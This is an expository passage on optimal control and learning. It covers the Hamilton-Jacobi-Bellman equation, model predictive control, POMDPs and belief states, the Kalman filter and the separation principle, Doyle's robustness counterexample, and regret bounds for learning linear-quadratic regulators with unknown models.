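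### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

Dynamic programming also has a continuous-time form, which gives a policy for every state. Over a short time h, the Bellman recursion says that the value now equals the cost h × ℓ(x, u) plus the value at the state h × f(x, u) further on. Expanding the value for small h and dividing by h leaves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

0 = ∂V/∂t + min over u of [ ℓ(x, u) + (∂V/∂x) f(x, u) ]

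The bracket is the Hamiltonian with ∂V/∂x in place of λ. Where V is smooth, the costate λ equals ∂V/∂x along the optimal trajectory. The maximum principle gives this gradient along a single trajectory, while the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation gives it everywhere.

For the continuous system dx/dt = 0.2x + u with running cost x² + u² and no final time, substituting V = px² into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation gives u = −px and p² − 0.4p − 1 = 0. The positive root is p ≈ 1.22, so under this policy the state decays at a rate of about 1.02 per unit of time. Most other problems have no such formula. Solving the equation on a grid is again subject to the curse of dimensionality, although limits on the action add no particular difficulty.

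The value function may also have corners. If a point moves along a line at a speed of at most 1 and must reach zero as quickly as possible, the value at x is |x|, which has no slope at zero. Corners also appear wherever two routes around an obstacle are equally good. Mathematicians handle them with viscosity solutions, a weaker notion of solution that does not require a slope at every point.

### Planning again at every step

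Model predictive control avoids computing a value for every state by planning only from the state the system is actually in. At each step, the controller:

1. measures or estimates the present state;
2. computes the best open-loop plan for the next N steps, leaving random disturbances out of the prediction;
3. carries out the first action of the plan, discards the rest, and returns to the beginning.

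Because every plan starts from the latest state, the whole procedure is a feedback policy.

In the running example without limits, the best N-step plan starts with the gain that the Riccati table lists for N steps left. A controller that plans four steps ahead therefore always uses the gain 0.788, and its total cost is almost optimal. A controller that plans one step ahead never acts, because no state cost in its plan depends on its action, and the state grows without bound however often it replans. Lee shows that adding a final-state cost s × x² stabilizes the system if s is above 0.2. With s = 1.952, this term equals the optimal cost of all the steps after the plan ends, so the controller uses the optimal gain for every N.

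Unlike a Riccati equation, the planner can include limits directly. For linear dynamics, quadratic costs and linear limits, the planning problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. For nonlinear dynamics, the solver usually finds only a locally best plan.

With a single state variable, limits on the action are easy to handle. If |u| ≤ 1 in the running example and there is no noise, the optimal policy is −0.794x, clipped to the limit. Limits on the state are harder. Suppose a cart starts at rest 10 metres from a target and the cost at each moment is the squared distance plus the squared acceleration. The LQR policy overshoots the target by 43 centimetres. If a wall stands 30 centimetres beyond the target, the cart hits it, because Q and R have no entry for the wall's position. A planner can include the wall as a constraint on every predicted position and brake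 earlier.

However, the plan must look far enough ahead. A cart moving at 1 metre per second with a braking limit of 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop. If the wall is 22 centimetres away and the plan covers only the next 0.2 seconds, the cart can continue at full speed without violating any constraint in the plan, even though it can no longer avoid a collision.

To prevent this, designers often require each plan to end in a terminal set, a region from which a known simple policy can continue forever without breaking a limit. In the running example with |u| ≤ 1 and no noise, the LQR policy can do this from any state with |x| ≤ 1.26. A plan from x = 3 needs four steps to reach this region, and a plan from 4.9 needs twenty. The state cannot be recovered from 5.1, so no plan of any length reaches the region.

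The terminal set also makes it possible to prove stability. After the first action, the rest of the old plan is still feasible, and adding one step of the simple policy restores it to full length. If that extra step lowers the terminal cost by at least the step's own cost, the new plan costs no more than the old one minus the cost of the first action. The cost of the best plan therefore falls at every step, which makes it a Lyapunov function.

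Both arguments assume an exact model and no disturbances. With noise and limits together, certainty equivalence fails. A disturbance may push the state to where the limited action is too weak, so it is better to correct somewhat harder beforehand, and a planner that leaves out the noise does not account for this. Robust versions tighten the limits to leave room for disturbances up to an assumed size, and stochastic versions allow each limit to be violated with a small stated probability.

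Lee's account of model predictive control in robotics shows how much the planning problem can now include. In 2018, researchers used it to make the four-legged MIT Cheetah 3 run, planning the forces of its feet on the ground with a simplified body model and a fixed schedule of footfalls. In 2025, Kim and colleagues built a controller for the four-legged HOUND that uses a model of the full body and decides during planning when each foot should touch the ground. In hardware tests, the robot trotted and reared up on its hind legs. Others have used a learned model for cutting food, where the forces are hard to describe with equations.

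Such controllers have to finish planning before the next action is due. The previous plan, shifted by one step, gives the solver a good starting point, and designers often stop the solver after a fixed number of iterations. A late plan starts from an old state, just as it would if a sensor reading were delayed. Lee therefore recommends predicting the state forward to when the action will take effect. Most robots also have to estimate part of their state from their sensors, so a plan that should avoid a wall may start from the wrong position.

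## Acting when the state is only partly observed

A robot's sensors rarely measure its whole state, and a blood sugar reading does not show how much insulin is still working. A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) extends the model to such cases. The state x still changes according to P(x′ | x, u), but the decision maker sees only a reading y, which has probability O(y | x) in state x. The decision maker knows both P and O. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces the framework to Åström's work in 1965.

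Earlier readings can improve the forecast even when the latest reading is known, so the latest reading is not a state. The best action may therefore depend on the whole history of actions and readings, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. If a patient receives one of five doses each day and then has one of ten possible readings, there are 50 possible histories after one day and about 9 × 10⁵⁰ after thirty.

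### The belief as a state

The belief b assigns each state its probability given all past readings and actions. The Bayesian filter updates it in two lines, one for the action and one for the new reading:

predicted b(x′) = Σ P(x′ | x, u) b(x), summed over x

new b(x′) = O(y | x′) × predicted b(x′) / (the sum of the same product over all states)

In the earlier machine example, the owner cannot see the machine's condition. She knows it is good after a repair, and after one run the probability that it is still good is 0.5. If a worn machine rattles 80% of the time and a good one 20%, hearing a rattle lowers this probability from 0.5 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, while hearing no rattle raises it from 0.5 to 0.8.

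The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the reading, so the belief has the Markov property. The expected reward is also easy to compute from the belief, as an average over states. Dynamic programming therefore applies, with the belief as the state:

V(b) = max over u of [ Σ b(x) r(x, u) + γ × Σ Pr(y | b, u) V(b′) ]

Here b′ is the belief after action u and reading y. In terms of the belief, the owner's rule of repairing after every third run, with no readings, means repairing whenever the probability that the machine is good falls to 1/8.

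The drawback is the size of the new state space. Ten bands of blood sugar give ten states, but a belief over them has nine free numbers. Even if the clinic rounds every probability to the nearest hundredth, there are about 4.3 trillion possible beliefs.

### The Kalman filter

In a linear system with normally distributed noise, the belief is always a normal distribution, so a mean and a variance describe it completely. The Kalman filter is the Bayesian filter for this case. Suppose the sensor in the running example gives y = x + v, where v is independent noise of variance 1. If the current estimate is x̂ with variance s, the filter takes these steps:

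1. It predicts the next state as 1.2x̂ + u, with variance s⁻ = 1.44s + 1.
2. It computes the gain L = s⁻/(s⁻ + 1), which is the weight on the new reading.
3. It adds L × (reading − prediction) to the prediction, and the variance falls to (1 − L)s⁻.

For example, suppose the estimate is 2 with variance 1, and the action is −1.5. The predicted state is 0.9 with variance 2.44, so L = 0.709. If the sensor then reads 3, the new estimate is 0.9 + 0.709 × (3 − 0.9) = 2.39, with variance 0.709.

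The readings change the estimate but not its variance, which settles at 0.661 whatever the sensor shows. An engineer can therefore compute all the gains in advance. The variance of the prediction settles at 1.952, the same number as p in the regulator's value function, because both follow the same Riccati recursion. (The numbers agree exactly only because the noise variances and cost weights all equal 1.)

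### When estimation and control separate

With the cost x² + u², the best action is −0.794x̂, which is the regulator's usual gain applied to the estimate as if it were the true state. Engineers call this result the separation principle, and the whole problem linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. The estimator solves a pure prediction task, since it minimises the expected squared error given the history, regardless of what the actions cost.

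The reason is that actions cannot change the estimation error. In the running example, the error e = x − x̂ follows

e(t+1) = (1 − L)(1.2 e(t) + w(t)) − L v(t+1)

The action drops out of the error because it moves the true state and the prediction by the same amount. The error therefore adds a fixed amount to the cost, and minimising the rest is the ordinary regulator problem with x̂ in place of x. Lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal prove the general case by comparing two copies of a system that receive the same noise, one with actions and one without, and showing that their errors are identical.

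Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* splits the optimal cost into the cost when the state is known and the extra cost that comes from having to estimate it. In the running example, the two parts are 1.95 and 1.23 per step.

| Controller | Average cost per step |
|---|---|
| exact state, gain 0.794 | 1.95 |
| Kalman filter, gain 0.794 | 3.18 |
| latest reading only, best gain (0.57) | 3.24 |
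| latest reading only, gain 0.794 | 3.81 |

The filter does only 2% better here than the best use of the latest reading alone, because one reading measures the only state variable. The difference is much greater for a drone whose sensor measures only position. No fixed gain on the latest position stabilises the drone, but a filter can estimate its velocity from successive positions.

The separation principle assumes that:

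- the dynamics and the sensor are linear, and the designer knows them exactly;
- the cost is quadratic and the actions have no limits;
- the disturbances and sensor noise have mean zero, are independent of each other and over time, and do not depend on the actions;
- the controller keeps all its past readings and actions, or a summary that loses nothing.

The noise need not be normal for the best action to be the regulator's gain times the expected state, a point stressed in the Montréal notes. Without normal noise, though, the expected state is no longer a linear function of the readings and may be hard to compute. In continuous time, the proof must also specify carefully which feedback laws are allowed. According to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011), early treatments overlooked that a nonlinear law makes the signals non-normal.

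Under these assumptions, one team can design the filter without knowing the cost function, and another can design the regulator without knowing how noisy the sensor is.

### Why the optimal controller can be fragile

Separation guarantees the lowest cost when the model is exact, but it does not guarantee that the system stays stable when the model is slightly wrong. In continuous time, a regulator that measures the full state is guaranteed to remain stable if the motor responds with any strength above half of what the designer assumed. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such guarantee holds when a Kalman filter estimates the state.

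His example has two state variables, of which the sensor measures one:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

The running cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The disturbance w has intensity σ and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The best action is −f times the sum of the two estimates, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects each estimate at a rate of d times the reading error, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

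Now suppose the motor delivers m × u, while the filter still assumes u. The two states and the two estimates form a system whose stability depends on a polynomial of degree four. Every coefficient of the polynomial has to be positive, and the constant one is

1 − (m − 1) d f

The loop is therefore unstable when m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 1, it is stable only for m between 0.92 and 1.056. With q = σ = 10,000, a motor 0.01% too strong makes it unstable. Since d and f are always above 4, a motor 6.25% too strong makes the loop unstable for every q and σ. If the controller could measure both states, the same regulator with q = 1 would be stable for every m above 0.47.

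The margin vanishes because the filter treats the effect of the motor's unexpected extra push as evidence that its state estimate is wrong. The filter multiplies the resulting reading error by d, the regulator multiplies the estimate by f, and the motor acts on the result. When both gains are large, the loop amplifies even a tiny mismatch by df. Doyle pointed out that designers often tried to improve a design by putting a small penalty on actions or assuming large disturbances, which raises these gains.

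The result rules out a general guarantee of robustness, but many LQG controllers are robust. In the running example, the loop with the filter stays stable for any motor strength between 0.33 and 4.77 times the assumed one. Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise, which makes the loop more robust but the filter less accurate under the real noise. In his example, if the designer assumes an enormous disturbance that enters only where the motor acts, the stable range becomes roughly 0.47 to 167. Control engineers often accept the loss of accuracy because they put robustness first.

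### Actions that gather information

In most problems outside the linear case, actions affect what the decision maker learns. Suppose the machine's owner can pay 0.5 for an inspection that takes no time and shows whether the machine is worn. The inspection earns nothing and doesn't change the machine. But if she inspects after every run and repairs the machine only when it is worn, a good machine is worth 59.7 to her, compared with 56.1 without inspections.

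In control engineering, an action has a dual effect if it changes both the state and the uncertainty about it. A 1974 theorem by Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse stated that, for systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and any kind of sensor, certainty equivalence holds for all cost weights exactly when actions have no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in half of the proof and gave a counterexample. Its sensor shows nothing at the first step and only the sign of the state at the second. The sign is most informative when the state is centred on zero, where it removes 64% of the variance. If an action pushes the state far to one side, the sign is known beforehand and reading it is useless. The action therefore has a dual effect, but certainty equivalence still holds. The first estimate is zero, so the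 certainty-equivalent action is also zero, and this happens to be the best action for learning too.

A person who always knew the machine's condition would never pay for an inspection, so a policy that imitates that person never inspects either. This problem matters in robotics, where developers often train an expert in a simulator that reveals the hidden state, then train a second policy to imitate the expert from camera images alone. *To Distill or Decide?* lists the lack of information-gathering actions as a known failure of this method.

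The same work tested the method on simulated walking and running, where cameras show most of the state and little deliberate exploration is needed. Imitation competed well with direct reinforcement learning when the motion was nearly deterministic, but less well as motor noise increased. It sometimes helped to train the expert with more motor noise than the final task had.

When the dynamics themselves are unknown, almost any action can provide information about them, and limiting losses while learning them becomes a separate problem.

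### When the controller forgets

The last assumption behind separation, that the controller keeps its past readings, may look like a technicality. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed what happens without it. His problem has two steps:

x₁ = x₀ + u₁
x₂ = x₁ − u₂

The starting state x₀ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The first controller observes x₀ exactly, and its action u₁ has cost k²u₁². The second controller has no action cost but observes only x₁ plus noise of variance 1, and the final cost is x₂². The dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is normal. If the second controller also observed x₀, the first could do nothing and the second could subtract x₀, making the total cost zero.

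Without that knowledge, the best linear rules have a cost of 0.96 when σ = 5 and k = 0.2. They either leave the state almost alone, so that sensor noise adds to the second controller's cost, or push it almost to zero, which makes the first controller's cost high.

Witsenhausen's nonlinear rule moves the state to +5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second controller then only has to distinguish two values ten units apart, which is easy when the noise has standard deviation 1. The average cost is 0.404 for the first step and less than 0.0001 for the second. The first action uses the state to signal the sign of x₀ to the second controller, which cannot observe x₀.

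This rule is not optimal. Witsenhausen obtained lower costs with more than two levels, but did not find the optimum. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, determined exactly when a linear rule is optimal. It always is for σ up to 0.5, but for σ = 5 it is optimal only if k is at least 1.98, so k = 0.2 is far inside the nonlinear region. In that region, they proved that the optimal first rule belongs to no "tame" family of functions, a class that includes every finite combination of polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. Under the optimal rule, the ratio of x₁ to x₀ does not converge as x₀ grows. This explains why no one found a closed formula in half a century of searching, although simple rules may still come close to the lowest cost.

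Linear rules can be optimal even when the controller forgets earlier observations. In *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, Bansal and Basar (1987) proved that in a family of two-step problems similar to Witsenhausen's, linear rules are optimal whenever the cost does not contain the product of the two actions. Witsenhausen's final cost, (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)², does contain this product.

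### How hard planning becomes

When the state is visible, dynamic programming solves the decision problem in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all the NP-complete problems, and computer scientists expect its hardest problems to need exponential time.

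Planning can be computationally hard when the state is hidden. Suppose the hidden state is a condition picked at random from a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false". At each step the decision maker sets one variable to true or false without observing anything, and at the end she earns 1 if the hidden condition holds. If she could see the condition, she would only have to satisfy that one, but because she cannot, a plan that always earns 1 has to satisfy every condition at once. Deciding whether such a plan exists is NP-complete.

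Accepting an approximate solution or a simpler policy does not make planning easy in general. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, review proofs that finding the best value to within a fixed error is also PSPACE-hard, and that with discounting over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given value. Finding the best policy that uses only the latest reading is NP-hard, and that policy can still be far worse than the optimal one.

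### Readings that reveal enough

These results concern the worst case, and the construction above gave no readings. Golowich and colleagues therefore assumed that readings are informative. Their condition, observability, requires that if two beliefs differ by some amount, the reading probabilities they imply differ by at least γ times that amount. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise satisfies it with γ = 1/2. The condition does not restrict the dynamics, which is useful because an engineer can often improve a sensor but not the system it measures.

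Under this condition, a filter that starts from the wrong belief ends up close to the right one, with an expected error of at most S(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ after t steps, where S is the number of states. Old information therefore matters little, and a policy that uses only a recent window of readings and actions is nearly optimal. Planning takes quasipolynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Golowich and colleagues also showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The guarantee is still far from practical. With ten states and γ = 1/2, the bound takes 72 steps to fall below 0.1, and a table of all windows of that length would be impossibly large.

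*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) weakens the observability condition, requiring only that some rule can guess the state from a single reading with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. Suppose a patient may have either, both or neither of two infections, and each day a test reports on one of them, picked at random. A population in which half the patients have both infections and half have neither produces the same distribution of test results as one in which half have only the first infection and half have only the second. Two different beliefs therefore predict identical readings, and observability fails. But each result leaves only two possible states, so a random guess between them is right half the time, and ρ = 1/2.

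Their algorithm relies on several guesses in a row being unlikely to all be wrong. With ρ = 1/2, the probability that ten guesses all fail is about one in a thousand. If the planner could identify the latest correct guess, it could compute the belief from that point and discard everything earlier. Since it can't, it keeps a probability for each of the last ten or so steps. The planning time is again quasipolynomial for a fixed ρ, but 1/ρ appears in the exponent. A useless sensor with ten states still has ρ = 1/10, so the method gains little there. A designer can compute the best ρ for a given sensor by linear programming, whereas computing the best γ is NP-hard.

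### Memory in place of beliefs

Updating a belief requires a model of both the dynamics and the sensor. A learner that has neither must learn from its history of actions and observations. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learning without further assumptions requires an exponential amount of data, so theorists have turned to special cases. One is the weakly revealing POMDP, in which sensor readings carry enough information about the hidden state that a polynomial amount of data suffices.

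The most common practical method treats the last few readings as the state. Programs that learned Atari games used the last four screen images, enough to show which way a ball is moving. This works when recent readings nearly determine the state. But *To Distill or Decide?* cites a result that, if the learner needs the last L readings to identify the state, the number of samples it needs can grow as Aᴸ, where A is the number of actions. With five actions and ten readings, Aᴸ is about ten million. If a simulator also reveals the hidden state during training, a polynomial number of samples is enough.

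A window of recent readings is an especially poor way to remember a single old fact. In the T-maze, a standard test, a sign at the start of a corridor shows whether the reward lies up or down at the far end, and everything in between looks the same. If the corridor is twenty steps long, the window must hold more than twenty readings to include the sign, and with four kinds of reading there are over a trillion possible windows.

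Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, replace the window with a moving average of the readings:

z(t) = λ z(t−1) + (1 − λ) y(t)

If each of the four kinds of reading has its own entry in y, the memory consists of only four numbers. With λ = 0.9, a sign seen twenty steps ago still contributes 0.012 to its entry, and with λ = 0.5 it contributes less than a millionth. Eberhard and colleagues proved that, for rational λ between 0 and 1, two different finite histories never give the same average, so in principle no information is lost. But the averages can be so close that a learner would need an extremely steep function to tell the histories apart.

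When λ is below 1/2, learning smooth functions of the average of past readings takes about as much data as learning from a window of recent readings. When λ is larger, it can take far less data in some problems, including the T-maze, where a standard reinforcement learning algorithm handled considerably longer corridors with the average than with a window. But a large λ makes the order of recent readings harder to recover, so the best setting depends on how long the learner has to remember and how much the order matters.

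## What an unknown model costs

A regulator or a Kalman filter needs a model, which in practice an engineer has to estimate from data. In static prediction, two rules that forecast equally well are equally useful. But a decision maker uses a model to compare actions, including actions that nobody took while the data were being collected, so two models that fit the data equally well can lead to very different policies.

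### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose the running example operates under its optimal policy, u = −0.794x, while an engineer records the states and actions. She wants to estimate a and b in x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), whose true values are 1.2 and 1. Every action in her record is −0.794 times the state, so the equation reduces to

x(t+1) = (a − 0.794b) x(t) + w(t)

The record therefore shows only that a − 0.794b is about 0.406. The true model satisfies this, but so does the model with a = 0.01 and b = −0.5. Both give the same forecast at every step, so more data from this policy will not distinguish them.

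The two models have different optimal policies. In the wrong model, the coefficient is 0.01 and deviations disappear on their own, so the optimal policy is u = 0.004x, which applies almost no control. On the true system, this policy multiplies the state by 1.204 at each step, so the state grows slightly faster than it would without control.

With several variables, the models (A, B) and (A − ΔK, B + Δ) are indistinguishable under the policy u = Kx for any matrix Δ, as Simchowitz and Foster (2020) point out in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*. Data from this policy can provide at most an estimate of A + BK, which *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) calls "closed-loop identification".

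An engineer who adopted the policy u = 0.004x would soon notice her mistake, because the state would grow when her model predicted that it would shrink. With other mistakes, the data fit the wrong model. Suppose her model has a = 2.6 and b = 2.4. The optimal gain for that model is exactly 1, and the model predicts that the state will shrink to 0.2 of its size at each step. With that gain, the true system's state shrinks by the same factor, since 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. Even if she refits the model and recomputes the policy after every step, the new data will always agree with her model, and her average cost per step will stay at 2.08, which is 6.7% above the optimum of 1.95. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) credits Polderman (1986) with the classical result that controllers that tune themselves in this way generally reach the optimal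 policy only if they identify the true parameters.

### Varying the actions

The engineer can fix this by adding variation to the actions that is independent of the state. Suppose she uses u = −0.794x + η, where η is random noise of variance s² that she generates. She can now estimate b by measuring how the next state responds to η alone. After N steps, the standard error of her estimate is about 1/(s√N).

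The noise η that provides this information adds 1 + p, or 2.95, to the average cost per step for each unit of its variance, because it increases the action penalty and also disturbs the next state. With s = 0.1, the average cost rises by 1.5%, and after 1,000 steps the standard error of b is 0.32, small enough to reject the model with b = −0.5. With s = 1, the standard error after 1,000 steps is 0.032, but the average cost is two and a half times the optimum.

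Control engineers call a sequence of actions persistently exciting if the pairs (x, u) keep spreading out in every direction, so that information about every parameter keeps accumulating. The actions must be varied as well as large enough. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) shows that a constant input may fail to separate two models that a sine wave can separate. For example, under a constant action of 1, the noise-free systems x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) and x(t+1) = 0.75x(t) + 0.5u(t) both settle at 2, and an engineer cannot tell them apart after that. If she keeps changing the action, the first system's faster response lets her distinguish them.

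With enough variety in the data, the engineer may not need to write down a model. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) builds on the fundamental lemma of Willems and colleagues, which applies to controllable linear systems without noise. If the inputs in a record of such a system vary enough, every trajectory the system can produce is a linear combination of stretches of that record. Suppose the running example, without noise, once went from x = 1 to 1.2 under no action, and once from 0 to 1 under an action of 1. To predict the next state from x = 5 under an action of −4, the engineer adds five times the first result to −4 times the second, which gives 2.

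### Small errors cost little

Estimates are never exact, but a small error in the model usually adds very little cost. Suppose the engineer knows that b = 1 but has the wrong value for a, and uses the policy that would be optimal if her estimate were right. This is certainty equivalence applied to an estimated model. Engineers have long worked this way, and Vernade and colleagues list self-tuning regulators for industrial plants among the early successes of adaptive control.

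| Estimate of a (true value 1.2) | Gain | Average cost per step | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.703 | 1.98 | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.618 | 2.09 | 7.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.462 | 2.66 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.266 | 8.44 | 332% |
| 0.3 | 0.153 | infinite | |

Doubling the error from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly quadruples the loss, because the cost curve is flat at its minimum. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, use an exact formula for the excess cost of a stabilising gain, which for this system is 2.95 × (variance of the state) × (error in the gain)². The error in the gain is roughly proportional to the error in the model, so the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the model error. This approximation fails for large errors, because the variance of the state also grows. If the estimate is below about 0.39, the gain is too weak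 to stabilise the system.

Mania and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for linear systems in general. The excess cost is at most a constant times the square of the estimation error, provided that the state is visible, the cost matrices are known and positive definite, the system is controllable and the error is small enough. With N independent samples, the parameter error typically shrinks like 1/√N, so the excess cost shrinks like 1/N.

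In the running example, their general theorem applies only when the error is below about 0.0005, although the table shows that an error of 0.1 is harmless. They also prove a quadratic bound for systems with noisy sensors, but the error it permits depends heavily on the system. This is consistent with Doyle's example, in which a motor 0.01% too strong makes the loop unstable.

### How many experiments

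Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, asked how much data a complete procedure needs, from experiment to controller. They assume that the engineer can restart the system from zero as often as she likes, apply normally distributed random actions for T steps, and observe the state exactly. Their procedure, Coarse-ID control, has three steps:

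1. Fit A and B by least squares. To keep the samples independent, the analysis uses only the last transition of each run.
2. Bound the distance between the fitted model and the true one, either from theory or by resampling the data.
3. Compute a controller that is stable for every model within that distance and has a low worst-case cost.

With N runs, the robust controller's relative excess cost is at most of order √((n + m)/N), where n is the number of state variables and m the number of inputs, times a constant that depends on the system. This bound shrinks more slowly than the 1/N rate of certainty equivalence. The robust controller has the advantage when data are scarce, because it tolerates larger model errors. In simulations by Dean and colleagues, the controller that treated the fitted model as exact often failed to stabilise the true system, even with plenty of data.

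Their bound on the estimation error is also conservative. In the running example with actions of variance 1, the bound requires about half a million runs to guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimate of b is within 0.1 of the true value, while a direct calculation gives about 380.

The analysis also shows that systems that amplify their inputs are easier to identify, although their instability makes them harder to control. In the running example, with runs of ten steps, the state has a variance of about 116 before the last step, and the standard error of a is one-eleventh that of b.

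### Learning while the system runs

An engineer often cannot restart the system and has to learn about it while controlling it. The usual measure is then regret, the total cost over T steps minus what the optimal policy would have cost over the same time. Regret includes the extra cost of varying the actions to learn about the system and of acting on a wrong model.

In the running example, suppose she uses certainty equivalence and adds noise of variance c/√t to the action at step t. By step t, the variances of the added noise sum to about 2c√t, so the squared error in her estimate of b is about 1/(2c√t). The excess cost per step is about 0.26 times this squared error. The factor is small because she knows a − 0.794b accurately, so an error in b comes with a matching error in a, and their effects on the gain partly cancel. Over T steps, the noise adds about 5.9c√T to the total cost and the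 estimation errors add about 0.26√T/c. The sum is smallest, about 2.5√T, at c = 0.21. After a million steps the regret is about 2,500, compared with a total cost of 1.95 million for the optimal policy.

Mania and colleagues derive the same rate for linear systems in general. The robust controller's loss is proportional to the error rather than its square, so the same trade-off gives a regret of order T^(2/3).

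Simchowitz and Foster proved that √T is the best possible rate when both matrices are unknown. With m inputs and n state variables, the optimal regret is of order √(m²nT), up to logarithmic factors. Certainty equivalence with random noise added to the actions achieves it if the engineer starts with a controller that stabilises the system. They assume a visible state, independent normal noise in the system and a known quadratic cost that penalises every deviation and every action. Their lower bound holds near every nondegenerate system. Any learner that does well on such a system must follow its optimal policy closely. The learner then cannot tell from its data whether it faces that system or a neighbouring one with a slightly different optimal policy, so it does badly on the neighbouring one.

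This result disproved a conjecture that regret could grow as slowly as log T. The conjecture was reasonable, because problems with similarly curved costs often allow logarithmic regret. It fails here because the learner lacks information about the actions it does not take.

Logarithmic regret is possible when the engineer already knows enough about the system. If she knows that b = 1, she can learn a from ordinary operation, because she observes a − 0.794 without adding any noise. The regret is then about 2.5 ln T.

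| Unknown in the running example | Regret after 10,000 steps | Regret after 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| a | about 23 | about 35 |
| a and b | about 250 | about 2,500 |

*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) shows exactly when regret grows like log T and when it grows like √T, for systems whose unknown parameters lie close to a known starting guess. The best regret grows like log T if every small change to the model that leaves the data under the optimal policy unchanged also leaves the optimal gain unchanged. If some such change alters the gain, the best regret grows like √T. In a third case, where none of the unknown parameters affects the gain to first order, regret stays bounded. The distance between the guess and the truth has to shrink like T^(−1/4) as the horizon T grows, so the result describes fine-tuning rather than learning from scratch.

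The cost function also determines which parameters matter. Vignola and colleagues consider problems whose cost function does not penalize actions. In the running example with cost x² alone, the optimal gain is a/b = 1.2, and the parameter changes that the data cannot reveal multiply a and b by the same factor. The models (2.4, 2) and (−0.6, −0.5) both fit the data and have the same optimal gain, so it does not matter which is true. For such problems, certainty equivalence with a short period of added noise at the start has an expected regret of order log²T. The algorithm must return to a safe controller if the state becomes too large or the estimates look unusable, because a rare failure can produce a loss large enough to dominate the average.

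### Linear systems that are hard to learn

Most of these regret guarantees assume that the engineer starts with a stabilising controller. In the running example, any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 stabilises the system. Finding a stabilising controller for a larger system can take an enormous amount of data.

Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, give a simple reason. Consider a system with two variables:

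x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + α x₂(t)
x₂(t+1) = u(t)

The action can reach x₁ only through x₂, and the engineer must know the sign of α to push x₁ the right way. If α is tiny, finding its sign takes a very long experiment. In the paper's main example, the action reaches the variable to be controlled through a chain of n variables, and each link shrinks the signal by a factor μ. If only the last link has an unknown sign, the signal is of size μⁿ⁻¹ when it arrives there. With μ = 0.5 and actions of variance 1, no method can find a stabilising gain with 95% confidence in fewer than about 240 steps when n = 5, or about 250,000 steps when n = 10.

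In that example, random disturbances reach only one variable, which makes the chain hard to identify. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* that the difficulty remains when disturbances reach every variable. They constructed pairs of nearly identical systems for which no single gain stabilises both. In one pair with ten variables, the systems differ by 0.002 in a single entry of B, and telling them apart takes about a million steps if the noise and the actions have equal variance. In an experiment, they left only one number unknown and estimated it by ordinary least squares from random actions. The number of steps needed to stabilise the system in 90% of trials still grew exponentially with the number of variables.

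A system can also be hard to learn because it responds too strongly. Tsiamis and colleagues study chains in which each variable adds up the values of the previous one. A small exploratory action at one end becomes a large disturbance at the other, so regret still grows as √T, but with a factor exponential in the chain's length. *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2020) proves that, even without noise, a controller that starts with no knowledge of the system can incur a loss exponential in the number of variables.

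These results do not make every large system hard, because the difficulty depends mainly on the controllability index, the number of steps that actions need to influence every state variable. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) uses this index to classify how hard systems are to identify. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed is at most exponential in the index, as long as no link in the chain is too weak. For a drone's position and velocity the index is 2, so the exponential growth has little effect.

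### Finite problems and the simulation lemma

In the clinic's problem with ten bands of blood sugar and five doses, the unknown model is a table of transition probabilities. The simulation lemma bounds how much errors in that table can change the estimated value of a policy.

Suppose each day costs between 0 and 1, and the probabilities in any row of the fitted table differ from the true ones by at most ε in total. Compare a policy's expected cost under the fitted table with its cost under the true one, switching from one table to the other a day at a time. A switch on day t changes the distribution of the next state, and this matters only through the cost of the remaining T − t days. The change is therefore at most ε(T − t)/2. Adding up over all days gives

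error in the value ≤ ε T(T − 1)/4

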